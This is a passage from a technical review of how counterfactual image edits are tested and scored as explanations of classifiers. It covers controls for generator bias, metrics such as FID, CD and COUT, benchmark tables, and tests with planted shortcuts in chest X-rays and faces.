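The classifier-free edits also had the best FID in both directions (27.5 and 37.5, compared with 38.4 and 48.8 for DiME). Each edit took a quarter of a second, compared with almost five minutes for DiME. On other data, the classifier gave the intended label to 98 percent of swaps between two types of white blood cell and 86 percent of swaps between two retinal conditions.

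The edits flip the label because an accurate tumor classifier responds to something about tumors. But the method would give the same picture for any other classifier. One classifier might respond to the brightness of the tumor and another to the swelling around it, and an edit that adds both would flip both labels. A convincing picture that changes the label is therefore no evidence of which feature a particular classifier uses. He and Gori don't claim otherwise. They also acknowledge that their split is not identifiable without strong assumptions, meaning that the images alone do not determine it.

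Edits made without a classifier could be a useful baseline for an audit. If the same generator edits the same scan with the classifier's guidance, and the result contains a feature that the baseline lacks, that feature is more likely to come from the classifier.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses such edits to rank visual concepts from a dictionary of 6,144 learned without the classifier. It changes one concept at a time and measures how often the edited images flip the classifier's prediction, counting an edit only if the intended concept changed. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the most active concept in the photographs was "trains", which doesn't explain how the classifier tells them apart. The ranking instead turned up graffiti and a concept labeled "tracks", which the edited images showed to be a view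 straight down a receding track. The evidence about the classifier comes from the ranking, but the decoder that draws the edits could still change other features along with the chosen one.

### Redrawing an image without changing it

Encoding an image and reconstructing it with the generator alters it slightly, and this may change a classifier's output. The reconstruct-only control measures this change by running the classifier on the unedited reconstruction.

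*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which edits chest X-rays with an autoencoder, reports that the classifier's disease predictions were often lower for the reconstruction than for the original, apparently because the autoencoder had removed some of the features that led to the high predictions. In *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with Stable Diffusion, reconstruction left the classifier's scores almost unchanged, although the generator had trouble with small text.

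This control can reveal the missing date stamp from the earlier example. The generator there never varied the stamp, so it gave identical edits for a classifier that relied on the stamp and one that ignored it. Redrawing a stamped photograph with that generator removes the stamp, which lowers the first classifier's score and does not change the second's. The control works only on photographs that contain the feature, and only if reconstruction loses it. Methods such as TIME convert a photograph into a noisy image that preserves much of its detail, so they might reproduce a stamp that the generator would never add to another picture.

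*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It used a diffusion editor to remove single objects from pictures and recorded whether a model's answer changed. The control used the same editor with an instruction to preserve the picture's content. On 500 pictures, removing an object changed 9.4 percent of one model's answers and the control changed 3.6 percent. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the figures were 13.8 and 8.0 percent.

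The paper concludes that editing artifacts alone don't explain the effect of removing objects, and the difference between the removals and the control is clear enough to support that. But the control changed 38 percent as many answers as the removals did in the first case and 58 percent as many in the second, so a single changed answer is poor evidence that the missing object mattered. The paper cautions that the control applies to the average and doesn't rule out artifacts as the cause of a change after any individual edit.

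Telling the editor to change nothing may also be too mild a control, because the editor might redraw less than it would for a real edit. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) matches the control to the edit. If the edit affects one region, the control has the editor redraw that region from a description of what is already there. For an edit to the whole image, the control uses the same editor to make the image slightly brighter or blurrier.

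Redrawing can also improve a model's performance. In *Chartographer* (2026), five vision-language models were on average more accurate on redrawn charts than on the originals, though this advantage disappeared at lower resolution. The models still did worse on charts with altered data than on the redrawn controls, so redrawing did not explain the drop.

### Several classifiers with one generator

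Trained classifiers can also serve as controls for each other. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, kept a pretrained encoder fixed and varied only the linear classifier on top of it. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy, but the counterfactual search gave different results for them. Equally accurate classifiers can therefore need different explanations, so a method that always gives them the same one is suspect.

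*DiG-IN* (2023) uses one diffusion model to generate images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. In the linear example, this is much more informative than explaining each classifier separately. The wrinkles-only and gray-hair-only classifiers had almost identical edits, but the edit that raises the first score relative to the second by 1 is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which adds wrinkles and removes gray hair. The generator's correlations still affect the result. If old-fashioned clothes accompany wrinkles more closely than they accompany gray hair, this edit will add the clothes too.

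*DiG-IN* compared an adversarially robust classifier with an ordinary one and produced objects that kept their shape but had smooth surfaces and little texture. The robust classifier's confidence rose while the ordinary one's stayed at zero. This suggests that the robust classifier relies more on shape. Another comparison exposed errors by CLIP. Real photographs gave the same results as the generated images, so the generator could not have caused those errors.

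No published experiment appears to combine several classifiers with several generators and record which features change. Väth and colleagues used seven classifiers but only one generator, and they reported scores rather than features. In a combined experiment, a change would probably come from the generator if it recurred with that generator across classifiers, and from the classifier if it recurred with that classifier across generators. The computation should be feasible, since the 92,400 edits took about two days on four GPUs.

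## What the standard evaluation scores measure

Papers that introduce counterfactual methods rarely run such control experiments. Most compare methods on a common set of scores, usually with ordinary face photographs.

| Score | What it compares | Runs the explained classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The edit's label and the target class | Yes |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | The overall statistics of edited and real images | No |
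| LPIPS | An original and its edit, through a pretrained vision network | No |
| Face verification accuracy | The person's identity before and after the edit | No |
| Mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) | Features such as glasses or gray hair before and after the edit | No |
| Correlation Difference (CD) | Attributes that change together in the edits and attributes that occur together in the dataset | No |
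| COUT | Class scores as edited pixels replace the original ones | Yes |
| Oracle agreement | The labels from the explained classifier and from a second classifier | Yes, but only for the final label |

A score computed without running the explained classifier is the same for any two classifiers whose counterfactuals contain the same edits, even if only one classifier uses the edited features.

### Flip rate

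The flip rate measures only validity, so a biased generator can score well on it, as He and Gori's classifier-free edits did on brain scans.

In *Counter-DECEIVR*, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026) edit deepfakes until a detector labels them real. They tried to rule out the possibility that the generator flips the labels by itself. No labels flipped when the generator only reconstructed the picture, so they concluded that the flips come from the detector's guidance. But their stronger settings also let the generator freely redraw part of the face, with the prompt "A real face". A better control would keep that redrawing and remove only the detector's gradient.

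A low flip rate can also make the other scores look better, because papers usually compute them only on successful edits. DiVE, an earlier method that searches a latent space for several different edits, had a published FID of 29.4 for smile edits but no published flip rate. Jeanneret and colleagues reran it for the DiME paper and found that it flipped only 44.6 percent of the labels. A version with 100 optimization steps flipped 92.0 percent, but its FID was worse, at 36.8.

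### Realism and closeness

FID passes two sets of images through a pretrained network, usually Inception-V3, and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, but because FID compares covariances, which record which features occur together, entangled edits can score better than faithful ones. Suppose the only two features are wrinkles and gray hair, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A method edits every face for the wrinkles-only classifier by reversing its wrinkles, so that a face one unit above average ends up one unit below. The faithful edit leaves gray hair unchanged, so the correlation in the edited set is −0.8 and the FID is 1.6. If the generator also moves gray hair by 0.8 for every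 unit of wrinkles, the edited set has the original covariance and the FID is 0.

*CounterFlow* computes one of its two FID scores by comparing edits with the target class alone. Such a comparison probably strengthens this preference, because any feature typical of that class improves the score.

FID also favors methods that hardly change the image, as *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* points out, because most pixels in the original and edited sets are then identical. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), which introduced ACE, proposed split FID (sFID) as a remedy. It compares the edits of one half of the photographs with the unedited other half. ACE's unfinished smile edits had a better FID than a version cleaned by the diffusion model (1.87 against 2.64), but their sFID was slightly worse (4.63 against 4.61). *Concept-based Visual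 Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses "sFID" for a different score, which computes FID in a sliding window to catch local artifacts.

Neither version of FID measures whether an edited image corresponds to its original. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* notes that a good generator could achieve a low FID while ignoring the input.

LPIPS compares each edit with its original, and lower values mean a closer match. It penalizes some of a generator's unnecessary changes but doesn't distinguish them from necessary ones. Ntrougkas and colleagues observe that a large, irrelevant edit affects LPIPS far more than a small, decisive one. A method can also exploit the neural network used to compute LPIPS. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) warns that powerful generators can find realistic-looking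 adversarial examples that fool such distance measures.

Face verification accuracy is the share of edited images that a face-recognition network matches to the person in the original, usually by requiring a cosine similarity above 0.5. Such networks learn to recognize people despite changes in age, pose and expression, so they may well ignore gray hair that the generator added by mistake. The threshold also hides differences in similarity. On CelebA smile edits, DiME and one version of ACE had accuracies of 98.3 and 99.9 percent, but their average similarities were 0.73 and 0.87. For images other than faces, the ACE paper replaces the face network with SimSiam, which is trained without labels, and calls the resulting score $S^3$.

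An edited image can keep a person recognizable and still be badly damaged. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, the baseline method flipped 99.8 percent of the labels and kept 95.1 percent of the people recognizable, both slightly higher than the new method's rates. But an ordinary face detector failed on 3.8 percent of the baseline's images, a much higher failure rate than on the new method's.

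### Counting changed attributes

MNAC uses an oracle network to predict the 40 attributes labeled in CelebA, before and after the edit, and counts how many change. Researchers usually treat a lower count as better, because a good explanation should change little. CelebA has a label for gray hair but none for wrinkles or date stamps, so MNAC misses some of the changes that matter.

Jeanneret and colleagues object that a method can get a low count of changed attributes while missing a real shortcut. Suppose a smile classifier also responds to rosy cheeks. A method that reveals this changes both the mouth and the cheeks, so it scores worse than one that edits only the mouth. The lower count is misleading here, but a high count isn't good evidence of a shortcut either, since the generator could have changed the cheeks by itself.

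Their alternative, introduced with DiME in 2022, is Correlation Difference. Let $q$ be the attribute that the edits are supposed to change, and let $\delta_a$ record what happens to attribute $a$ in an edit according to the oracle: 1 if it appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if it stays the same. Then

$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \big| c_{qa} - c^M_{qa} \big|$$

where $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between $q$ and $a$ in the dataset's labels, and $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$ over a method's successful edits. A low CD means that attributes change together in the edits about as strongly as they occur together in the dataset.

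The classifier affects this formula only by determining which edits count as successful. In a hypothetical example, the labels "old" and "gray hair" have a correlation of 0.5, and the classifier uses only wrinkles. Half of the edits make a face look older, the other half make a face look younger, and the oracle classifies both attributes correctly.

Suppose the generator adds gray hair in a quarter of the first group and removes it in a quarter of the second. The covariance of the changes is 0.25, and their standard deviations are 1 for age and 0.5 for gray hair. Their correlation is therefore $0.25/(1 \times 0.5) = 0.5$, the same as the correlation between the labels.

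| Edits | Share that change gray hair | Correlation of the changes | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the dataset's correlation, whatever the classifier uses | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Faithful to a classifier that ignores gray hair | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Faithful to a classifier that flips only if wrinkles and gray hair both change | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

The generator that copies the dataset gets a perfect score for both classifiers, while the faithful edits for each classifier score worse. The correlation in the second row is undefined because gray hair never changes, but a few random oracle errors would give it a value near zero.

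Correlation Difference (CD) would be a reasonable test if the classifier had learned each correlation exactly as strongly as it occurs in the labels. A classifier trained on the dataset probably learns some of these correlations, but the purpose of an audit is to find out which.

An ablation of ACE suggests that the generator itself can improve CD. Jeanneret and colleagues passed unfinished smile edits through the diffusion model, which added noise and removed it again without guidance. CD improved from 3.05 to 1.68, while MNAC hardly changed (3.48 to 3.43). They take this as evidence that the generator captures the dependencies between attributes, which could let it improve CD without help from the classifier. The classifier did have some influence here, though, because ACE had optimized these edits to flip the label after such a pass.

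DiME had a CD of 2.30 on CelebA, compared with 2.36 for the 100-step version of DiVE. Spread over 40 attributes, the difference is 0.0015 per attribute. Jeanneret and colleagues use this small gap to argue that DiME's larger lead on MNAC (3.72 against 4.63) is misleading.

### COUT

COUT, short for counterfactual transition, comes closest to testing faithfulness, because it runs the explained classifier on partly edited images. It ranks the pixels by how much the edit changed them, then copies them into the original in that order, often in ten steps. After each step, it records the classifier's scores for the original and target classes. With $f_k(x_{(t)})$ as the score for class $k$ after step $t$, the area under each curve is

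$$\text{AUPC}_k = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\tfrac12 f_k(x_{(0)}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} f_k(x_{(t)}) + \tfrac12 f_k(x_{(T)})\Big]$$

and COUT is the area for the target class minus the area for the original class. If the classifier switches with full confidence at the first of ten steps, COUT is 0.9. If it switches only at the last, COUT is −0.9.

COUT can expose a biased generator. Suppose an edit for the wrinkles-only classifier also turns the hair gray. If the hair pixels change more than the wrinkle pixels, they go in first. If they take up the first six steps and the label flips at the seventh, COUT is −0.3. But if the wrinkle pixels change more, they go in first, the label flips at once, and COUT is 0.9 despite the gray hair. COUT ranks pixels by how much they change, which has little to do with whether the classifier uses them. A faint mark that decides the label would therefore go in late and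 lower the score of a faithful edit.

COUT also can't detect when the generator leaves out a feature the classifier uses. If the generator can't draw the date stamp and adds deep wrinkles instead, the edit can still get a good COUT score, because the wrinkle pixels do raise the classifier's score.

COUT also depends on a method's objective. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), the FastDiME paper, attributes ACE's better COUT to ACE only needing to cross the decision boundary, whereas FastDiME maximizes the probability of the target class. A weaker edit can therefore score better without being more faithful.

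Published COUT values are hard to compare. For DiME's smile edits on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, the ACE paper reports a COUT of 0.65. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports −0.28 for the same method, dataset and attribute. Ntrougkas and colleagues report an average of 0.990 in one test, although their ten-step formula can't give a value above 0.95 when the detector labels the starting image correctly. Evidently, the calculation varies between papers or differs from its description.

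### The oracle problem

MNAC, CD and oracle agreement all depend on a second network's predictions for the image. For the first two, Jeanneret and colleagues fine-tuned a face-recognition network on CelebA, the same dataset that DiME's generator and the classifier were trained on. All three networks could have learned the same correlations. For example, if the oracle's gray-hair output partly responds to wrinkles, a faithful edit that changes only the wrinkles will count as changing the hair too.

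An oracle that predicts the class can be wrong in a similar way. Suppose it gives wrinkles and gray hair a weight of 0.5 each, while the classifier being explained uses only wrinkles. The faithful edit $(1, 0)$ raises the oracle's score by 0.5, and the entangled edit $(1, 0.8)$ raises it by 0.9. If a face needs a rise of 0.7 to change the oracle's prediction, only the entangled edit passes the test.

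An oracle's score can be misleading whether or not the oracle shares the classifier's shortcuts. If the classifier relies on date stamps, a faithful edit adds a stamp and leaves the face unchanged. This edit will fail the check by an oracle that ignores stamps, but a misleading edit that adds wrinkles will pass. Both edits may pass if the oracle also relies on stamps.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* proposed an oracle score, the share of edits to which the oracle and the explained classifier give the same label, and warned that the score "could tell more about the oracle" than about the classifier. Its results support the warning. On CelebA-HQ makeup edits, the pixel search of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell scored 82.8 percent, not far below a generative method's 89.9 percent, even though its changes were tiny and looked adversarial. On handwritten digits, rescaling the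 pixel values and retraining the networks to match lowered the score for pixel-search edits from 73.4 to 48.3 percent.

The paper also proposed the Label Variation Score, which uses a separate oracle for each attribute and measures how much each oracle's prediction changes. A reader can then decide which changes are acceptable, such as lipstick changing along with makeup. The separate scores are more informative than a single total, but they don't show whether the classifier or the generator caused a change.

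More recent work still depends on oracles. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses a second network with the same architecture as the network being explained, and treats close agreement between the two as a sign that an edit is meaningful. If the two networks also share training data, they could easily agree because both learned the same shortcut.

### What recent benchmarks report

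The table below shows results for age edits on CelebA-HQ. The 2024 rows are from *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024), which takes its figures for other methods from earlier papers. Its method, GCD, finds a single direction in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder that flips labels across a whole dataset. The 2025 rows are from Qiao and colleagues, whose method is CECAS. The 2024 rows include ACE with an $\ell_1$ penalty on pixel changes, which favors fewer changes, and with an $\ell_2$ penalty, which allows broader ones.

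| Benchmark | Method | Labels flipped | FID | CD | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ACE $\ell_1$ | 95.0% | 5.3 | 5.40 | 0.40 |
| 2024 | GCD | 96.0% | 9.5 | 3.92 | 0.30 |
| 2024 | ACE $\ell_2$ | 95.0% | 16.4 | 4.21 | 0.53 |
| 2024 | DiME | 97.0% | 18.7 | 4.29 | 0.56 |
| 2024 | TIME | 89.9% | 20.9 | 4.29 | 0.31 |
| 2025 | CECAS | 96.2% | 5.6 | 5.33 | 0.55 |
| 2025 | ACE | 63.5% | 9.7 | 5.73 | 0.06 |
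| 2025 | DiME | 94.6% | 17.8 | 4.00 | −0.33 |

Which method looks best depends largely on the score used. In the 2024 results, ACE $\ell_1$ has the best FID but the worst CD, GCD has the best CD but the worst COUT, and DiME has the best COUT but nearly the worst FID. COUT rankings also differ between papers, as DiME has the worst COUT in the 2025 results.

Ntrougkas and colleagues found a clearer split between realism and COUT in their deepfake tests. On one dataset and detector, their method and DISC, which fits a separate network to each image, both flipped almost every label. DISC had the better FID (14.3 against 18.7) and LPIPS (0.018 against 0.036), but its COUT was only 0.19, compared with 0.82 for their method. They argue that neither FID nor LPIPS has a simple "better" direction for counterfactuals, since a perfect value means nothing changed. They therefore vary the editing strength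 of each method and compare whole curves of COUT against FID.

Even so, they found one effect of the generator by looking at the pictures. At strong settings, their method removed a person's glasses, which they attribute to the generator's prior rather than to the detector. Such an edit could still flip the label and look realistic.

CECAS shows how a method can score well while hiding a classifier's reliance on spurious features, which an audit is meant to find. It penalizes changes to features it classes as spurious, although Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on them. When they strengthened the penalty, fewer labels flipped, and they infer that shortcuts had caused many of the flips. One defect they cite in ACE is a dark patch on some women's chins after ageing, which they trace to the correlation between beards and age among men. If the classifier had learned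 that correlation, the patch would be a useful finding, but none of their scores tests whether it had.

GPT-4o graded the edits from 1 to 10 for validity, sparsity, closeness and realism. On CelebA-HQ age edits, CECAS scored 6.19, ACE 5.76 and DiME 3.95. Part of the sparsity grade depends on whether the changed regions are causally relevant to the class, so an edit that correctly exposes a shortcut could lose points.

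Many evaluations still cover only validity, realism and closeness. *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, reports flip rate, classifier confidence, pixel distances, LPIPS, FID and sFID. Väth and colleagues recommend LPIPS, FID, target accuracy and oracle target accuracy as a minimal set. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) adds the probability density of the edit's latent code. Of the three methods it compares on CelebA, REVISE had the best density but the worst FID (443, compared with 105 and 124), so two measures of plausibility can rank the same method first and last.

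*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated scores were generally only weakly associated with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, and that combining more scores did not predict those ratings better.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* defines faithfulness in terms of the classifier. It requires the edit to be realistic, to keep its new label under small realistic changes, and to point in the direction that changes the classifier's decision most directly. The entangled edit $(1, 0.8)$ would fail the last condition, because its cosine similarity with the wrinkles-only classifier's weights is 0.78 instead of 1. But according to the paper, nobody can check these conditions directly on real images, so it uses indirect scores such as the non-adversarial rate, which tests whether a flip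 carries over to a retrained classifier.

The ACE paper's best evidence of faithfulness comes from a test outside its score tables. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown. They photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the frown changed the classifier's label from "young" to "old". The test covered only one person, but both images were real photographs, so generator artifacts could not have caused the change.

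## Tests with planted shortcuts and classifier repair

Photographing one person with and without a frown tests one guess about one classifier. Researchers can test counterfactual methods more systematically by deliberately giving a classifier a shortcut. They add a mark to most of the training images of one class, or select images so that some existing feature predicts the label, and train the classifier on these images. Then they check whether each method's edits change the planted feature.

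This gives the test only a partly known answer, because a classifier trained on images with a shortcut might not use it. To check, the experimenter has to run the classifier on real images where the shortcut and the label disagree, such as healthy lungs with the mark. If accuracy drops sharply on these images, the classifier relies on the mark.

Studies most often leave the generator's training data uncontrolled. A generator trained on the same doctored images may add the mark whenever it adds the disease, regardless of which one the classifier uses.

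### Four combinations of classifier and generator

Suppose two classes, "healthy" and "diseased", are equally large, and a mark agrees with the label in 90 percent of the images of each class. The correlation between disease and mark is then 0.8, the same as between wrinkles and gray hair in the earlier example. Let the biased classifier use only the mark and the unbiased one only the signs of disease. The biased generator learned from these images, and the unbiased generator learned from images in which the mark and the disease are unrelated. The linear formula gives these edits, listed in the order signs of disease, mark:

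| | Biased generator | Unbiased generator |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | (0.8, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Unbiased classifier | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

The simplest test applies a method only to the biased classifier, and the method passes if its edit changes the planted mark. If the generator is biased, the method would pass with either classifier, so the result means little unless the experimenter also tests the unbiased one. If the generator is unbiased, the edits for the two classifiers have nothing in common, and a change in the mark is good evidence about the classifier.

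An unbiased generator needs training images in which the mark appears equally often in both classes. A generator trained on clean images has a coverage gap because those images never contain the mark. If the biased classifier also gives the disease a little weight, the edit will show only disease, and the method will fail the test even if its search works perfectly.

If the mark agrees with the label in every image, the correlation is 1. A biased generator then gives both classifiers the edit $(1, 1)$, so even comparing their edits shows no difference between them. These predictions come from a linear model, and some real generators have done better.

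### Smiling and gender

An older test ties smiling completely to gender in a set of face photographs, so that, for example, all men smile and no women do. A method passes if its edits change both attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues, who cite the Progressive Exaggeration paper as an example, consider this test too extreme. In CelebA, many attributes correlate with smiling to different degrees, so success with one complete correlation is weak evidence that a method can reveal several partial ones. They also object to using a classifier trained on the unaltered dataset as the oracle, because this assumes that the attributes in that dataset are unrelated. They proposed Correlation Difference instead, but a generator can satisfy it by copying the dataset.

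The objection is sound, and a complete correlation causes two further problems. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy on such data by using the smile, the gender or any mixture of them, so nobody knows what the edits should show until the classifier is tested on smiling women and unsmiling men. The photographs also include no smiling women, so a generator trained on them may change the gender whenever it adds a smile. The xGEMs experiment on hair color was better designed, because it compared two classifiers with the same generator.

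### Dots and devices in chest X-rays

In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) also compared two classifiers. For one dataset, they put a black dot in the center of chest X-rays, mostly ones showing pneumonia. For a second, they selected X-rays so that medical devices such as pacemakers appeared mostly in patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Their image counts imply a correlation of about 0.69 between the dot and pneumonia, and about 0.81 between the devices and pleural effusion.

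Two classifiers were trained on each dataset, an ordinary one and one using Group-DRO, which treats subgroups such as healthy patients with a dot separately during training so that relying on a shortcut no longer helps. A CycleGAN trained under the classifier's supervision made the edits. It apparently learned from the same X-rays, so it was biased with both kinds of classifier.

To measure the result, they trained a detector $d$ to recognize the dot or the devices, and defined the Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS) as

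$$\text{SCLS} = |d(x) - d(x')|$$

The score is high if the edit adds or removes the artifact.

| Planted artifact | Ordinary classifier | Group-DRO classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black dot | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Medical devices | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Standard measures did not reveal the difference. With the dots, the edits changed the ordinary classifier's output by 0.91 and the other classifier's by 0.96, and the edited images were about as similar to the originals in both cases.

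This result is better than the linear example would suggest. Most of the pneumonia images in the GAN's training data had dots, yet its edits for the Group-DRO classifier mostly left the dots unchanged, so most of the 0.80 seems to come from the ordinary classifier. The remaining 0.12 could come from the generator, from a classifier that still uses the dot slightly, or from the detector. Detector errors are a bigger concern for the devices, whose detector had an AUC of only 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kumar and colleagues also trained a separate GAN for each classifier, so some of the difference could come from the two training runs.

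They mark a low SCLS as good, which makes sense for judging whether a classifier has avoided the shortcut. But if a classifier relies on the dot, a faithful edit has to change the dot, so the score should be high.

*DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) aims for a low SCLS in the explanation itself. It guides a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient and adds a detector's gradient that opposes changes to the artifact. On X-rays with planted dots, the detector lowered the SCLS from 0.74 to 0.06, while the share of labels flipped rose from 90 to 100 percent.

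Ordinary signs of disease can't explain those label flips. The classifier correctly classified only 2.2 percent of real effusions without a dot and 8 percent of real healthy lungs with one. An edit that flips the label and leaves the dot alone should produce one of these two kinds of image, yet the classifier gave every edited image its target label. Something else in the edits must have changed its output, perhaps exaggerated signs of disease or a faint pattern. Fathi and colleagues list minor changes throughout the image as a limitation. The edits may illustrate pleural effusion well, but they don't show that this classifier relies on the dot.

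### Editing the shortcut itself

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* uses FastDiME to add or remove the shortcut, then measures how much the suspect classifier's output changes, rather than changing the label and looking for the shortcut. A second classifier, trained to recognize the shortcut, guides the diffusion model, and a mask confines the changes to a small region.

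The experiment used classifiers trained on three versions of each dataset, in which 100, 75 or 50 percent of the positive images contained the shortcut. At 50 percent, the shortcut did not predict the label. The table shows the average absolute change in the classifier's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Shortcut and label | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
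| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler marks, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile, age | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

All three classifiers received the same edited images, so the differences along each row come from the classifiers. The order is as expected, but the last column is not zero. Using pacemakers would not have helped that classifier in training, yet its output changed by 0.12, almost as much as the output of the classifier trained at 75 percent.

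The signed averages separate these two classifiers better. Removing a pacemaker lowered the output by 0.14 on average for the 75 percent classifier and raised it by 0.01 for the balanced one, whose individual changes evidently canceled out. On faces, the balanced classifier's output fell by 0.09 when FastDiME removed a smile and by 0.04 when it added one. Adding and removing a smile are unlikely to shift the output in the same direction, so the redrawing itself probably affected it.

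According to the paper, a generator can reproduce correlations from its training data and change the disease along with the shortcut. To prevent this in the medical data, the shortcut classifier was trained only on images of sick patients, so that it could not use disease as a clue to the shortcut. This seems to have worked for pacemakers, because visible changes to the disease would also have shifted the balanced classifier's average.

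The method can measure how much a classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, such as pacemakers, but it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### SCE and images with known features

In the 2025 paper that introduced the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), Bender and colleagues tested methods on Square, a dataset of artificial images that each show a small square on a plain background. The images differ only in the brightness of the square and background and in the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label depends on the square, but the background's brightness correlates with the label and the background covers far more pixels. The classifier therefore learns to use the background, so a faithful edit should change the background.

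SCE takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier. On Square, it flipped every label with the smoothed copy but only 2 percent with the original classifier, probably because the search gets stuck where the original's output is nearly flat.

Bender and colleagues measured two aspects of faithfulness. For the first, they trained another copy of the classifier from different random starting weights and defined the non-adversarial rate as

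$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{edits that flip both the classifier and the copy}}{\text{edits that flip the classifier}}$$

An edit that exploits one network's particular weights should fail on the copy. The second measure, the dominant rate, is how often the edits mainly change the dominant feature (here the background), divided by how often that feature determines the classifier's prediction when the two features conflict. The ideal is 100 percent.

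The table compares the methods on Square, on faces with a copyright tag that predicts smiling, and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the source hospital predicts whether there is a tumor.

| Data | Method | Labels flipped | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 36.7% |
| Square | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0% |
| Square | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% |
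| Square | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% |
| Faces with tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Faces with tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% |
| Faces with tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% |
| Faces with tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 81.7% |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Tissue | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 64.8% |

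DiME flipped 88.5 percent of the labels on the tagged faces, but only about one flip in eight carried over to the copy. Most of its flips were therefore adversarial, even though a diffusion model generated every image. ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate on Square means little because it covers only 3.4 percent of the images. SCE clearly did best on Square, though the non-adversarial rate favors it somewhat, since SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the rate is measured with another.

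In an ablation on Square, SCE without the mechanisms that keep edits sparse still flipped every label, and 93.6 percent of the flips carried over to a second network. But the dominant rate fell from 103.9 to 25.8 percent. Edits can therefore flip the label on both networks and still mostly show the wrong feature, which the non-adversarial rate does not detect. An entangled edit should carry over easily because it does change the feature that both networks use.

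The dominant rate is more informative, but it requires knowing the competing features in advance. The evidence from ordinary photographs is less clear. SCE can produce a second explanation that must differ from the first, and for a blond-hair classifier it either changed the hair color or altered male and female features. Bender and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a shortcut. They may be right, but blond men are rare in CelebA, so a generator trained on those faces could also have linked blond hair with female features. They don't say in the main text whether the generators in the planted tests were trained on biased or balanced images.

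### Repairing the classifier

Another way to test the edits is to see whether they help to fix the classifier. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, proposed the procedure, abbreviated CFKD. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people.) It works as follows:

1. The method edits each training image toward another class. It continues past the decision boundary until the classifier is 80 percent confident, because images right at the boundary would hardly move it.
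2. A teacher compares the original with the edit and decides whether the feature that really defines the class has changed.
3. If it has, the edit joins the training data with the target label. If only something irrelevant has changed, the edit keeps the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

The teacher can be a person or an oracle classifier trained on data without the shortcut. Suppose an edit changes the classifier's prediction from "blond" to "not blond" by altering a copyright tag. The teacher rejects the edit, and the classifier trains on the edited image with the label "blond". *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses the same rule.

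The 2023 experiments used faces in which a tag, a brightness shift or a color shift predicted blond hair. With the strongest correlation, the classifier was nearly perfect on images with the same correlation, but its accuracy fell to as low as 50 percent, or chance, on balanced images. Repair brought accuracy on the balanced images closer to the oracle's 91 percent but lowered it on the biased validation images, so a developer who checked only the biased images would have rejected the repaired classifier.

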